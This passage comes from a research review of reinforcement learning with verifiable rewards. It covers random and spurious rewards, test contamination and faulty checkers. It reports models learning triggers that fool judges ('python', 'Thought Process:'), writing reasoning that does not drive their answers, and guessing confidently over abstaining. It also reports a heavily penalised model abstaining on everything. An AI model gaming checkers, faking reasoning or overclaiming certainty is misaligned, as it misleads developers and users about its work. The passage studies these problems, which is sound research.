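Flawed share of correct rollouts = (1 − p)b / (pa + (1 − p)b)

With a and b fixed, this falls as p rises. The table uses a hit rate of 0.9 for sound reasoning, and the middle columns use 0.1 for unsound reasoning. The last column gives the hit rate for unsound reasoning that would keep the flawed share at 30%.

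| Share of sound reasoning, p | Accuracy | Flawed share of correct rollouts | Unsound hit rate needed for 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 26% | 31% | 0.10 |
| 0.4 | 42% | 14% | 0.26 |
| 0.6 | 58% | 7% | 0.58 |
| 0.8 | 74% | 3% | Impossible (above 1) |

This also holds when results are averaged over easy and hard questions. If sound and unsound reasoning each reach the right answer at a fixed rate, then on every question where sound reasoning becomes more common, the number of flawed positives falls and the number of correct answers rises. If Ding and colleagues' model was learning to reason soundly, either the judge was reporting flaws that were not there, or unsound reasoning was reaching the right answer more often.

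Judges do make such errors. Mang and colleagues compared Gemini 2.5 Pro's verdicts with those of their annotators on 859 solutions with correct answers. Gemini missed only 9 of the 304 flawed solutions, but it wrongly marked 93 of the 555 sound ones as flawed. A judge with that error rate would mark about 17% of solutions as flawed even if all of them were sound.

But a floor of 17% would not keep the measured share at 30%. If the true share fell from 31% to 3%, as in the table, the share measured by a judge with Gemini's error rates would fall from 42% to 19%. Ding and colleagues used a different judge. On a separate test, it flagged 91% of the flawed solutions, and about 15% of the solutions it flagged were sound. It flagged only 10.9% of the larger model's correct answers on AIME 2025, so its floor does not seem to be near 30% on every kind of problem.

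Unsound reasoning therefore probably came to produce correct answers more often. This would also explain why Wen and colleagues' judge typically rejected about 30% of correct rollouts even on training questions that their model almost always answered correctly. Unless most of those rejections were mistaken, unsound reasoning on these questions led to the correct answer nearly every time.

This could be bad news if shortcuts have replaced blind guesses, or fairly good news if the model has progressed from hopeless attempts to nearly complete derivations that omit a check, which also count as flawed. Ding and colleagues found that flawed positives were most common on problems the model seldom solved and much rarer on those it usually solved. The model may therefore have produced new flawed positives on hard problems it was beginning to solve as fast as it replaced old ones with sound reasoning.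 Sorting the flaws into Mang and colleagues' six kinds at several stages of training would help distinguish these possibilities, which a single figure for all flaws cannot do.

### Reasoning that does no work

A judge who looks for invalid steps assumes that the written reasoning produced the answer. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* tests that assumption with two measures.

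The first is causal importance. The researchers cut the reasoning off after k tokens and make the model answer at once. Let p_k be the probability that it gives its original answer, and p_T the probability when it has all T tokens of reasoning. Then:

Causal importance = the average, over k from 1 to T, of JS(p_k, p_T)

JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a measure of how different two probability distributions are. Here it compares two weighted coins that land heads with probabilities p_k and p_T. In bits, it ranges from 0 when the coins are identical to 1 when one always lands heads and the other always lands tails.

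If the original answer has a probability of 0.9 from the first token, cutting the reasoning short doesn't change that probability, so causal importance is 0. If the probability is 0.1 for the first 80% of the reasoning and then jumps to 0.9, causal importance is about 0.42.

The second measure, sufficiency, tests whether a reader could get the answer from the reasoning alone. The researchers remove the answer from the text and have another model, GPT-4o-mini, work it out, once with the original question and once without it. The reasoning scores 1 if both attempts give the same answer and 0 if they don't. The test is lenient because reasoning can pass even if it leaves out some steps.

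The researchers trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small model, separately on each of 40 puzzle tasks. Causal importance fell during training on 19 tasks, and sufficiency fell on 17. On 18 tasks, causal importance ended below 0.1. When asked to rearrange a grid of numbers, for example, the model increasingly described the operations in general terms without carrying them out. Another small model, trained on a number puzzle called futoshiki, ended up writing only "reasoning process here", a phrase from its instructions.

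A low causal importance score does not prove that the reasoning was useless. If a model works out the answer in the first tenth of its reasoning and spends the rest checking it, the score cannot exceed about 0.1, even though that first tenth was essential.

The researchers therefore trained further copies to answer without reasoning, keeping the other settings the same. On tasks where both measures had ended below 0.15, these copies were about 5 percentage points more accurate on average after training than the copies that reasoned. On the other tasks, the copies that reasoned were 18 points more accurate. This is much better evidence that the model did not need its written reasoning on the first group of tasks.

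RLVR did improve the reasoning on some tasks. Both measures reliably rose where accuracy improved by more than 50 percentage points. Sufficiency fell on 63% of the tasks with smaller gains. Across all 40 tasks, gains in accuracy correlated with gains in sufficiency, but not significantly with causal importance.

Hard mathematics was another exception. On the hardest problems in the MATH collection, accuracy rose from 11% to 56%, causal importance from 0.23 to 0.51 and sufficiency from 0.23 to 0.42. Accuracy rose by slightly under 50 points, so the size of the gain is probably not the main factor. Training seems more likely to improve the written reasoning when the model cannot easily solve the problem without it.

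Neither measure tests whether the steps are valid. The researchers illustrate the improvement in mathematics with a question about the area between y = |x| and y = −|x| + 3. The region is a square with diagonals of length 3, so its area is 4.5. After training, the model's reasoning was longer and more concrete, but it described the region as a triangle with a base of 6 and a height of 1.5, which also has an area of 4.5.

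A simple test for luck, replacing the 3 in the question with another positive number c, would also fail to detect this coincidence, because the square and the equivalent triangle would both still have area c²/2. To expose the error, a developer would have to change the slope of the lines or ask for something other than the area.

### Holding a belief for a reason

Philosophers use the term "basing relation" for the connection between a belief and the reasons for which someone holds it. A juror might see conclusive fingerprint evidence but believe the defendant is guilty because she dislikes his face. She has a good reason for her belief but does not base it on that reason. Arthur, the wishful thinker, had the same problem.

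On the usual view, a belief is based on a reason only if the reason helps produce or sustain it. The juror would still think the defendant guilty if the prosecution withdrew the fingerprint evidence, which suggests that the belief isn't based on that evidence. Causal importance applies a similar test to a model by removing some of its reasoning and measuring whether the answer changes. This is only a rough test of basing, because a model might need the extra tokens for a hidden calculation that doesn't use their meaning.

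The basing relation affects how we should interpret flawed positives. If a model's answer does not depend on its written reasoning, an error in that reasoning does not make the answer lucky. The answer may have come from a reliable ability that the text does not show, as with the clairvoyant Norman. Likewise, flawless reasoning does not show that an answer was well founded if the model had already guessed it.

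An annotator who reads only the text can therefore mistake a lucky answer for a well-reasoned one, or the reverse, even if she correctly identifies every invalid step. This is probably a bigger problem for simple puzzles, which a model can often solve without writing anything down, than for hard mathematics, where its answers seem to depend more on what it writes.

### Successful actions with wrong explanations

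Chacón Sartori's compiler experiments showed a similar gap. Of the language model's actions, 72% succeeded, but only 41% of its explanations were correct. Even if every correct explanation accompanied a successful action, 43% of the successful actions (31% of all actions) would still have had a wrong explanation.

Chacón Sartori counted an explanation as correct if the measurement it mentioned changed as predicted. This test is imperfect because a measurement can change by coincidence, and a real effect can be too small to detect. He estimates that each percentage could be off by 10 to 15 points.

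When the model instead adjusted the settings used to train a neural network, its explanations held up 90% of the time, but only 60% of its actions succeeded. The success rate had exceeded the rate of correct explanations by 31 points in the compiler experiments, and here it fell short by 30, a swing of 61 points. The 95% confidence interval for this swing runs from 33.1 to 91.3 points, so its direction is fairly certain but its size is not.

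Chacón Sartori suggests that the two tasks differ in how much the model can observe. A compiler's effects on a processor are mostly hidden, so the model falls back on familiar advice from its training text. The advice often works, but the usual explanation for it may not apply. In neural network training, the model can see that something has gone wrong but not which remedy will work. This is plausible, though the tasks also differ in other ways. For example, the model had 12 possible actions in the compiler experiments and 24 in the neural network experiments. Chacón Sartori does not claim to have shown that observability caused the reversal.

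He concludes that success and accurate explanations show that an AI system understands what it is doing only if its actions are also properly based on those explanations. His figures do not measure this connection directly, because a model can give a correct explanation but choose its action for another reason.

In one neural network experiment, the model correctly attributed unstable learning to a change of training algorithm. It then limited the size of the updates, a standard remedy, but the network's error on held-out data rose from 0.77 to 1.17. A reward based on that error would have penalised the correct diagnosis along with the failed remedy. In the compiler experiments, an outcome reward would have reinforced many of the wrong explanations.

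## Random rewards, wrong rewards and faulty checkers

An outcome reward goes only to correct answers, though the model may have reached them badly. *Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested rewards that had little or nothing to do with correctness. In one experiment, a coin toss decided whether each rollout earned a reward, and the model's score on a mathematics test still rose by 21 percentage points.

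The model was Qwen2.5-Math-7B, from a family that Alibaba trained heavily on mathematics. Before the experiment, it answered 49.4% of MATH-500 problems correctly. The researchers trained separate copies with GRPO for 300 steps, each with a different rule for giving a rollout a reward of 1 or 0.

| Reward | What earned a 1 | Gain on MATH-500 (points) |
|---|---|---|
| True | The correct answer | 29.1 |
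| Majority | The untrained model's most common answer in 64 attempts | 27.1 |
| Incorrect | A wrong answer that the untrained model often gave | 24.1 |
| Random | A coin toss | 21.4 |
| Format | Any answer inside a box | 13.8 |

For the incorrect reward, they used only training questions where the untrained model's most common answer was wrong, and rewarded rollouts that repeated that answer. With the random reward, accuracy still eventually rose by 15 to 20 points when they set the chance of a reward at 70%, 30% or even 0.1% instead of 50%.

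The effect was smaller on newer problems. On AIME 2024, random rewards raised the score by 10.2 points and true rewards raised it by 15.3. On AIME 2025, which the model could not have memorised, true rewards clearly raised the score the most, and the other rewards changed it by between −0.4 and +4.5 points.

The result also depended on the model. Shao and colleagues repeated the experiment with eight others. The general-purpose Qwen2.5 models gained from every reward except, in some cases, the random one. Meta's Llama models and the Allen Institute for AI's OLMo2 models rarely gained from spurious rewards and sometimes got worse.

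### A habit the model already had

Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote Python code in 65% of its MATH-500 responses, although it could not run any. This habit was useful, and most of the other models lacked it. For example, when asked for the distance between the points (2, −6) and (−4, 3), the model wrote a short program and made up its output, 10.816653826391969. That number is almost exactly right, and the model then gave the correct answer, 3√13.

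The model's responses with code were correct 60.9% of the time, compared with 28.0% for those without. With most rewards, training raised the share of responses containing code to about 90% within 15 steps. With random rewards, the share rose more slowly, to 95.6%. Averaged over the rewards, 58.3% of the improvement came from questions where the model switched from plain language to code.

To test whether code was causing the improvement, Shao and colleagues made the untrained model begin every response with "Let's solve this using Python." Its accuracy rose from 49.4% to 64.4%. The same sentence lowered the accuracy of Llama3.1-8B-Instruct, which did not have the habit of using code, from 36.8% to 15.2%.

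Code is only part of the explanation. When the researchers withheld the reward from any rollout containing Python, the format reward stopped helping, but the incorrect reward raised the MATH-500 score as much as before. They suggest that training also strengthened other useful behaviors, such as not repeating text. The incorrect reward may also have carried some information about good reasoning, because many of the wrong answers were close to the right ones.

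### Does clipping favour likely behaviour?

This does not explain how rewards assigned by coin toss could strengthen any habit. Many correct answers are rewarded, but many are also penalised. Over many groups, a sound derivation gets a positive advantage no more often than a blunder does, so the increases and decreases in its probability should cancel. Oertell, Zhan and colleagues point out that the expected update is exactly zero.

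GRPO does not follow the expected update exactly, because it uses clipping. The algorithm can make several updates from one batch of rollouts, and clipping limits how far these updates move each token's probability, usually to 20% above or below its value when the model wrote the rollout. Once the probability passes the upper limit, only penalties still affect it, and once it passes the lower limit, only rewards do. With random rewards, the updates cancel on average inside the limits, but outside them they all push the probability back.

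Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, explain why clipping can favour tokens that are already likely. If a token's probability is 0.5, the limits are 0.4 and 0.6, and the probability can pass either one. If it is 0.85, the limits are 0.68 and 1.02, and the probability can't pass the upper one because it can't exceed 1. It can therefore be pushed back up after falling below the lower limit, but never pushed back down for passing the upper one. On this account, clipping makes a model do more of what it already tends to do, which for Qwen2.5-Math-7B includes writing code.

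Shao and colleagues tested this by removing clipping in three ways. Random rewards increased both code use and accuracy with clipping, but neither rose in the same way over 650 steps without it. When they repeated the unclipped runs with other random seeds, however, the results varied widely, and some runs still reached high accuracy.

Oertell and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on random rewards with two algorithms that follow the expected update more closely than GRPO does. The model's performance stayed flat, as the theory predicts. GRPO, also with random rewards, improved it with one random seed and worsened it with another. On a much simpler problem, choosing between two equally good options, GRPO drifted towards whichever was more likely at the start. So GRPO can favour behaviour that is already likely, but this does not reliably make a model better at mathematics.

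In *Exploration vs Exploitation*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) dispute the clipping account altogether. When they ran the random-reward experiment several times on the same model and training questions, accuracy often improved without clipping and sometimes declined with it. Clipping never affected more than 0.2% of tokens.

They also calculated that the ordinary part of the update was at least 17 times as large as the correction from clipping. This doesn't settle whether clipping mattered, because with random rewards the ordinary part averages out to zero, while even a small bias can build up. The total of random pushes grows only with the square root of their number, so a bias 17 times smaller that always pointed the same way would catch up after about 300 updates. The repeated runs are better evidence against clipping as the main cause.

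Chen and colleagues propose instead that random rewards help models that are already strong on the training questions. A version of Llama trained to imitate DeepSeek's reasoning model rose from 65.6% to 76.6% on MATH-500 within 100 steps before its training broke down, and a run with clipping produced similar gains. Neither the smaller Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B nor the 7B model trained on harder problems from past AIME competitions improved in the same way.

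Their explanation compares random rewards with true ones. Suppose n of the G rollouts in a group are correct, and each rollout's credit is its reward minus the group's mean reward. On average, replacing true rewards with coin tosses reduces the correct rollouts' total credit by n(G − n)/G. In a group of sixteen, the reduction is 4 if eight are correct but only 1.75 if fourteen are, so a strong model loses less credit.

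However, the loss is also 1.75 if only two rollouts are correct. A true reward would have given the correct rollouts exactly n(G − n)/G in credit, so losing that amount to coin tosses leaves them with none on average. The formula helps explain why a strong model's score fluctuates less under random rewards, but not why the score goes up.

### Had the model seen the test?

Another explanation is contamination, meaning that the model's original training text included the test questions. MATH-500 problems and their solutions are easy to find online. To check for this, Wu and colleagues gave models only the first part of each problem. One problem asks for how many integers n > 1 the number 2²⁴ is a perfect nth power. Given only "For how many positive integers n > 1 is", the general-purpose model Qwen2.5-7B produced the rest of the question word for word and then gave the correct answer, 7.

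Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed 54.6% of the problems exactly and gave the right answer to 53.6%. The figures for Llama3.1-8B were 3.8% and 2.4%. On a version of LiveMathBench released in May 2025, after the Qwen model, neither model completed any problem exactly. These results are strong evidence that Qwen2.5-Math-7B had seen many of the MATH-500 problems.

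If the model already remembered the answers, its starting score of 49.4% is surprisingly low. The test format may partly explain this. Wu and colleagues found that the standard chat template, the fixed text that developers put around each question, considerably lowered the untrained model's score. Much of the gain from training only brought the score back to the level the untrained model could reach without the template. Shao and colleagues themselves found that adding meaningless placeholder text to the prompt sometimes raised the starting score. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu compared the scores in several reinforcement learning papers, including Shao and colleagues' paper, with official or standardised results and found discrepancies.

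If leaked questions explain the gains, spurious rewards should not help with new questions. To test this, Wu and colleagues wrote a program that generates arithmetic problems, called RandomCalculation. It combines whole numbers from 0 to 100, and fractions, squares and cubes made from them, in up to 20 steps of addition, subtraction, multiplication and division. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 700 problems of a given length and tested it on 300 others.

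The answers often have many decimal places, so an all-or-nothing reward would almost never pay. The true reward in this experiment was graded instead. If a is the model's answer and b the correct one:

r = 1 − 0.5 × min(|a − b|, 1) − 0.5 × min(|a − b| / |b|, 1)

(A tiny constant added to |b| prevents division by zero.) If the correct answer is 200, an answer of 200.4 earns about 0.8, and one far from 200 earns 0.

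With the true reward, the model improved steadily and eventually beat the best of sixteen attempts by its untrained version. Random rewards produced no reliable improvement. An inverted reward, given for wrong answers, quickly ruined its performance. Wu and colleagues conclude that contamination is the main reason spurious rewards had seemed to work.

The experiment shows that random rewards are not a general way to improve arithmetic. But besides being new, RandomCalculation differs from MATH-500 in its type of task, which could explain some of the difference in results. It consists entirely of long calculations, where a model gains little from choosing a better method. Its true reward also had a finer scale than the coin toss.

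Yan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Rewards Paradox*, looked for signs of recall inside Qwen2.5-Math-7B by comparing the original model with a version trained on spurious rewards. As training with incorrect rewards went on, the answers to MATH-500 problems became more predictable to the model, but the full text of the problems and answers became less predictable. In Llama, both became less predictable.

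They traced the recall of answers mainly to layers 18 to 20 of the network. When they restored the original weights in part of these layers, accuracy on MATH-500 questions they had classed as leaked fell from 98% to 86%. The same change made no difference on LiveMathBench. They also tried reducing the activity of certain neurons only when a question looked memorised. This removed 19 of the 128 correct answers the model had gained on MATH-500 through training, and had no effect on AIME 2025 or LiveMathBench.

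This is good evidence that recall produced some of the gains, but 109 of the 128 new correct answers stayed correct in the test. The test may not have suppressed recall completely, or most of the gains may have had other causes. The researchers' way of identifying leaked questions is also doubtful. They classed a question as leaked if the model got it wrong before training and right afterwards, yet the original model scored 78% on the leaked MATH-500 questions in the experiment with the weights. They also treated Minerva as contaminated, although in Wu and colleagues' test Qwen2.5-Math-7B could complete only one of its 272 problems when given the first 60% of the text.

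### The same rollouts, different gains

Contamination cannot explain gains on problems created after the model was trained. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (Mao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) found such gains on newly generated arithmetic word problems. It used an OLMo2 model whose developers had published checkpoints, which are copies saved at different stages of its original training.

The researchers compared a checkpoint from the end of general pretraining with one from slightly later, after the developers had begun adding carefully selected text. Each checkpoint generated a set of rollouts, to which the researchers assigned random rewards. They then trained both checkpoints on both sets, keeping the rollouts and rewards in each set identical for the two checkpoints. They ran each combination 16 times, for 500 updates per run.

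| Source of the rollouts | Checkpoint trained | Starting accuracy | Best final accuracy | Mean gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier checkpoint | Earlier | 2.5% | 9.5% | +0.6 |
| Earlier checkpoint | Later | 13.5% | 80.0% | +4.5 |
| Later checkpoint | Earlier | 2.5% | 14.0% | +2.9 |
| Later checkpoint | Later | 13.5% | 57.0% | +13.7 |

The later checkpoint gained more on average from either set of rollouts. Both checkpoints trained on the same rollouts, so the proportion of correct ones cannot explain the difference. Mao and colleagues suggest that the later checkpoint had abilities it was not yet fully using, and that some of the random updates happened to reinforce them.

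The best runs are a misleading guide to how well this works. The run that reached 80.0% gained 66.5 points, which accounts for nearly all of the mean gain of 4.5 points across its group of 16. The other fifteen runs gained less than half a point on average. When the later checkpoint trained on its own rollouts, the gains were spread across more runs, and the group's mean gain would still be nearly 12 points without its best run.

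Mao and colleagues prove that a coin-toss reward gives the model no information about which answers are correct. Choosing the best run also brings that information back, because a developer can find the run that reached 80.0% only by marking its answers. Without correct answers to compare with, the developer would have to pick a run at random and could expect only the average result.

Mao and colleagues also trained twelve checkpoints from the later stage on random rewards, this time with rollouts that each model generated as it learned. Even the mean change varied widely between checkpoints, from a loss of 11.8 points to a gain of 26.8, and it exceeded 10 points for only three of them.

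The question text mattered surprisingly little. The researchers replaced every question with random tokens but kept the instruction to solve a mathematics problem and show the reasoning. One checkpoint's score on real problems rose from 20.5% to 68.5% in its best run. When they replaced the instruction with random tokens too, no run exceeded 23%. The instruction may have prompted the model to write in the style of a worked solution, and some runs strengthened this habit by chance.

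### Why a higher score does not show what the reward taught

None of these explanations accounts for all the results. Clipping can favour likely behaviour, but Chen and colleagues saw gains without it. Recall probably inflated the scores on MATH-500, but not on newly generated problems. Most plausibly, random-reward training changes how often a model does things it can already do. Which of these become more frequent depends on the starting model, the prompt, the algorithm and chance. If the model has a useful habit but applies it inconsistently, even a small change can raise its score considerably.

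A developer who sees a score rise during training therefore cannot conclude that the model learned the skill from the reward. Qwen2.5-Math-7B gained 29.1 points on MATH-500 with true rewards and 21.4 with random ones. Shao and colleagues also tested two published methods, one that rewards agreement with the model's own majority answer and one that trains on a single question. Both worked well on Qwen models but usually failed on others. The conference version of *Spurious Rewards* (2026) recommends testing new methods on several families of models and including a spurious reward as a control.

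The same control can show that correct rewards make a difference. For the OLMo2 checkpoint from the end of general pretraining, correct rewards raised accuracy by 79.5 points on average, compared with 4.3 for random ones. The information in the reward clearly contributed to a gap that large, though the model may still have been learning to use abilities it already had.

Random rewards pose a different problem from lucky answers. If a coin toss decides whether a model is rewarded for calculating the distance between two points, the reward is accidental but the answer may be well founded, unlike a guess of 1/4 that happens to be right. Here the developer is at risk of epistemic luck, because they may correctly believe that a method improves a model but base that belief on a score that would have risen anyway. Rewarding good reasoning would not remove this risk. A developer who tried it on Qwen2.5-Math-7B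 and saw a gain of 20 points would still need to check how much random rewards could raise the score.

### When the checker accepts wrong answers

Ordinary RLVR isn't meant to reward wrong answers, but checkers make mistakes. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviewed 58 studies of these mistakes and their effects on training. It found that programs that compare a final answer with a known one mostly err by rejecting correct answers, such as "0.5" when the known answer is "1/2". In one audit, four configurations of widely used checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of answers that were mathematically identical to the reference.

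Tests of computer programs more often make the opposite mistake and accept wrong answers. A test runs the program on a few inputs and compares the outputs with the expected ones, so a program with a bug can pass if none of those inputs exposes it. Language models acting as judges also tend to be too lenient, and some have approved a response consisting only of a colon.

*When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Zhang, 2026) tested what happens when a model trains on tests that some wrong programs pass. Zhang preregistered the study, fixing the main analyses before collecting the data. Two groups of models trained on the same 250 short Python tasks from the MBPP collection. One group earned rewards for passing the original tests, about three per task, and the other for passing a separate set of about a hundred automatically generated tests per task. Everything else was the same, and Zhang scored both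 groups on new tasks with the stricter tests.

Zhang trained the main model, Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B-Instruct, with GRPO for 400 steps, using five random seeds per group. The original tests inflated the training reward by 8.37 points. But on new tasks, the pass rate of models trained with the stricter tests was only 0.20 points higher than that of models trained with the original tests. The upper bound on this difference was 0.75 points, well below the 1.5 points Zhang had decided in advance to treat as negligible. The differences for two other small models, from DeepSeek and Meta, were also within that margin.

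The stricter tests were also imperfect, so Zhang examined all 2,821 programs that had passed the original tests but failed the stricter ones during the main model's training. About 48% were wrong. Most of the rest were acceptable programs that the stricter tests had wrongly rejected. Training with the original tests therefore rewarded some buggy programs, but this did not measurably harm the model's performance on other tasks.

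One likely reason is that the model did not learn to produce more of these programs. Their share was as high in the first training steps as it was later, and the untrained model made the same errors. A bug that a task's three tests fail to catch is rewarded on that task, but repeating it on other tasks would seldom be rewarded.

Zhang could also predict which tasks the errors would occur on. Before training, the model wrote 16 programs for each task, and Zhang counted how many passed the original tests but failed the stricter ones. This count correlated strongly with the number of wrongly rewarded programs during training (a rank correlation of 0.80, where 1 would be perfect agreement). A developer could use the same check, which takes little compute, to decide which tasks need better tests.

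These results are reassuring for small models on short tasks. Larger models might still find and exploit the gaps over longer training, though errors did not increase in a preregistered extension to twice as many steps. The main model also improved less on new tasks that resembled the leaky ones, where wrong programs could easily pass the original tests. That analysis was exploratory, and the other two models did not clearly show the same result.

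### Errors a model can learn to trigger

Other faulty checkers have ruined a model completely. Gupta and Joshi argue that the kind of error matters more than how often it occurs. An error is random if its probability depends only on whether the answer is correct, and systematic if its probability depends on some other property of the question or the response, such as a particular word. A systematic error is exploitable if the model can produce that property often enough for training to reinforce it.

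Random errors mostly slow training down. If a checker rejects 10% of correct answers and accepts 20% of wrong ones, a correct answer still earns 0.7 more on average than a wrong one, so Rad and colleagues predict slower progress. In one study that Gupta and Joshi review, researchers reversed the rewards on 40% of the questions, and Qwen2.5-7B still rose from 4.8% to 72.0% on MATH-500, compared with 75.9% when the rewards were accurate.

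But random errors are not always harmless. In the same study, Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when the researchers reversed the rewards on only 30% of questions, though the theory had predicted slower progress, not a collapse. In another study, reversing the rewards for 10% of individual rollouts did more damage than reversing them for up to 15% of whole groups.

Exploitable errors can be far worse, because the model can earn a reward without solving the problem. In an experiment by Egashira and colleagues, a checker for arithmetic problems accepted any wrong answer that contained the word "python". After training, the model answered only 0.6% of problems correctly, compared with 85.6% when the checker was accurate. When the checker accepted wrong answers that began with "Certainly", accuracy levelled off at 64.3%. A trigger that worked only half the time had no such effect, because using it did not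 earn enough reward.

Egashira and colleagues found that the damage depended on how much the trigger improved a response's expected reward, multiplied by how often the model used the trigger before training. The same two factors determined whether the shortcut spread in the earlier calculation.

Models have also found such triggers in judges that nobody had deliberately weakened. One judge tended to approve responses that opened as though reasoning would follow. After a model was trained on that judge's rewards, 94% of its outputs contained only "Thought Process:". In another study, 5 of 10 training runs on mathematics problems collapsed, mostly because the model learned to submit nothing.

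Zhang's faulty tests were systematic, since they accepted the same wrong program every time, but no word or format would get a wrong program through on every task. Gupta and Joshi report that errors tied to particular questions either reduce accuracy gradually or have a limited effect. This may also help explain why the incorrect reward did so little harm to Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Each wrong answer earned a reward on only one question, so the model had no single wrong answer it could give everywhere. Some of the supposedly wrong answers may also have been right. When another group built a similar set from a model's mistakes, 16.4% of the answers were correct.

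The distinction also applies to correct answers with faulty reasoning. Gupta and Joshi point out that if a developer really wants to reward valid reasoning, the checker makes an error when it accepts such an answer. On that view, a blind guess is like the trigger that worked only half the time, and a shortcut is like the word "python".

A checker that performs well at the start of training may also get worse as the model changes. In one study in the review, a judge without access to the correct answers rejected 68% of a weak model's wrong answers but only 17% of a stronger model's. A test like Zhang's, which uses the untrained model's programs, can therefore miss errors that appear later. In a long training run, a developer would need to repeat the test with the model's latest responses.

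## Guessing, confidence and chance outcomes

An outcome reward encourages guessing even when the checker never makes a mistake. Suppose a model has a 30% chance of answering a question correctly. If it answers, its average reward is 0.3, and if it says "I don't know", it gets nothing. Over a long training run, sound reasoning usually replaces guessing because it succeeds more often, but "I don't know" cannot replace guessing because it is never rewarded.

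### Why models guess instead of admitting ignorance

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) use this incentive to help explain why models confidently state plausible falsehoods. They asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts the model gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in the autumn.

Pretraining is part of the explanation. Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model cannot work out the ones it has hardly seen. Kalai and colleagues calculate that if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, developers should expect the pretrained model to get at least 20% of birthday questions wrong.

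Later training could teach the model to say that it doesn't know, but the tests that developers use to compare models discourage this. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks, and nine gave no credit for admitting uncertainty. On such a test, a model that guesses whenever it is unsure outscores an otherwise identical model that admits it. OpenAI's summary, *Why language models hallucinate*, adds that these falsehoods are not inevitable, because a model can abstain.

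The standard reward in RLVR has the same form as these tests. In *TruthRL*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained Llama3.1-8B-Instruct on factual questions with a right-or-wrong reward, and its abstentions soon fell almost to zero. The way GRPO calculates advantages explains the fall. If a group contains one "I don't know" and seven wrong answers, all eight rollouts get the same reward, so their advantages are zero. If the group also contains a right answer, "I don't know" gets the same negative advantage as the wrong answers. Training therefore sometimes penalises abstaining and never reinforces it.

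### Penalties for wrong answers

Kalai and colleagues propose deducting points for errors. A right answer earns 1, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t), where t is the confidence that the examiner wants a model to have before it answers. If the model's chance of being right is p, its expected score for answering is:

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) = (p − t)/(1 − t)

This is above zero only if p is greater than t. For a threshold of 0.75, the penalty is 0.75/0.25, or 3. (The paper gives 2 for this case, but a penalty of 2 corresponds to a threshold of two-thirds.) If a model has an 80% chance of being right, answering earns 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points on average, so it should answer. At 70%, answering earns −0.2 points on average, so it should abstain. The guess with a 30% chance of being right, which earned an average of 0.3 under the outcome reward, now loses 1.8 points on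 average.

Kalai and colleagues want test instructions to state the threshold, as some school examinations do. But telling a trained model about a penalty may not change its behavior. Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025), in *Honesty over Accuracy*, told 11 leading models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, that they would lose 1, 5, 25 or 100 points for a wrong answer. At 100 points, a model should answer only if it is more than 99% sure. The models typically abstained less than 1% of the time and got more than 10% of their answers wrong, whatever the penalty.

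Mohamadi and colleagues then put the penalty into the training reward. They trained a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, on puzzles about knights, who always tell the truth, and knaves, who always lie. Without a penalty, about 15% of its answers were wrong and it almost never abstained. With a penalty of 1, 2 or 5, wrong answers fell below 2%. The model abstained on 5–10% of the easy puzzles and 60–95% of the hard ones, so it had learned to tell them apart. With a penalty of 20, it abstained on every puzzle.

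They repeated the experiment with Qwen3.5-4B on hard problems from the MATH dataset. The scores in the table are points per 100 problems, calculated from the percentages.

| Penalty in training | Correct | Wrong | Score if an error costs 1 | Score if an error costs 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 88.6% | 11.4% | 77 | −25 |
| 1 | 87.6% | 6.25% | 81 | 25 |
| 10 | 62.9% | 2.75% | 60 | 35 |

The penalty of 1 halved the errors with almost no loss of right answers. The model trained with a penalty of 10 abstained on 34% of problems. Per hundred problems, it gave about 26 fewer right answers and 9 fewer wrong ones than the unpenalised model, so about three-quarters of the answers it withheld would have been right. That is sensible if an error does ten times as much harm as a right answer does good, since the model should then answer only when it is at least 91% confident, but it would frustrate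 students who wanted help with homework.

Wei and colleagues found a similar tradeoff with a penalty of 1 for wrong answers. Their Llama model could consult retrieved documents, and they averaged its results over four sets of factual questions. With the right-or-wrong reward, it answered 52.2% of questions correctly and 47.7% wrongly. With the penalty and the option to abstain, it answered 44.4% correctly and 18.8% wrongly.

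Penalties for wrong answers can also stop a model from learning. *KARL* (2026) describes an "abstention trap" early in training, when many groups contain only wrong answers and abstentions. In these groups, abstaining always has a positive advantage, so the model may give up on questions that it could have learned to answer. The size of the penalty makes no difference in these groups under GRPO, because dividing by the standard deviation cancels it. If one rollout in eight abstains and the other seven are wrong, the abstention gets an advantage of √7, or about 2.65, whether the penalty is 1 point or 10. Mohamadi and colleagues used Dr. GRPO, which omits that division, but with a penalty of 10 their model was still abstaining on 97% of easy puzzles around step 80. Abstention fell to about 10% by step 300.

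Other work from 2026 adjusts the reward for abstaining to the difficulty of the question. In *TIAR* (2026), abstaining earns 1 if all the attempts at a question fail, 0 if half succeed and −1 if they all succeed. A fixed reward of 0 makes answering worthwhile only above a 50% chance of success. The paper presents its reward as an improvement on this, but the threshold stays at 50% and only the incentives on each side of it get stronger. *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026) applies a similar idea to models that search for information, and sets a minimum for the estimated chance of success so that the model does not give up too early on hard questions. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) reports the simpler result that moderate rewards for abstaining cut wrong answers without severely reducing performance, particularly in larger models.

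### Paying for accurate confidence

A threshold only makes a model decide whether to answer. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, instead train a model to give an answer along with its confidence, a number q between 0 and 1. If c is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is:

R = c − (q − c)²

The squared gap is called the Brier score. It is a proper scoring rule, which means that a forecaster gets the best expected score by stating the true probability. A right answer earns 1 − (1 − q)² and a wrong one earns −q². If the answer has a probability p of being right, the expected reward is therefore:

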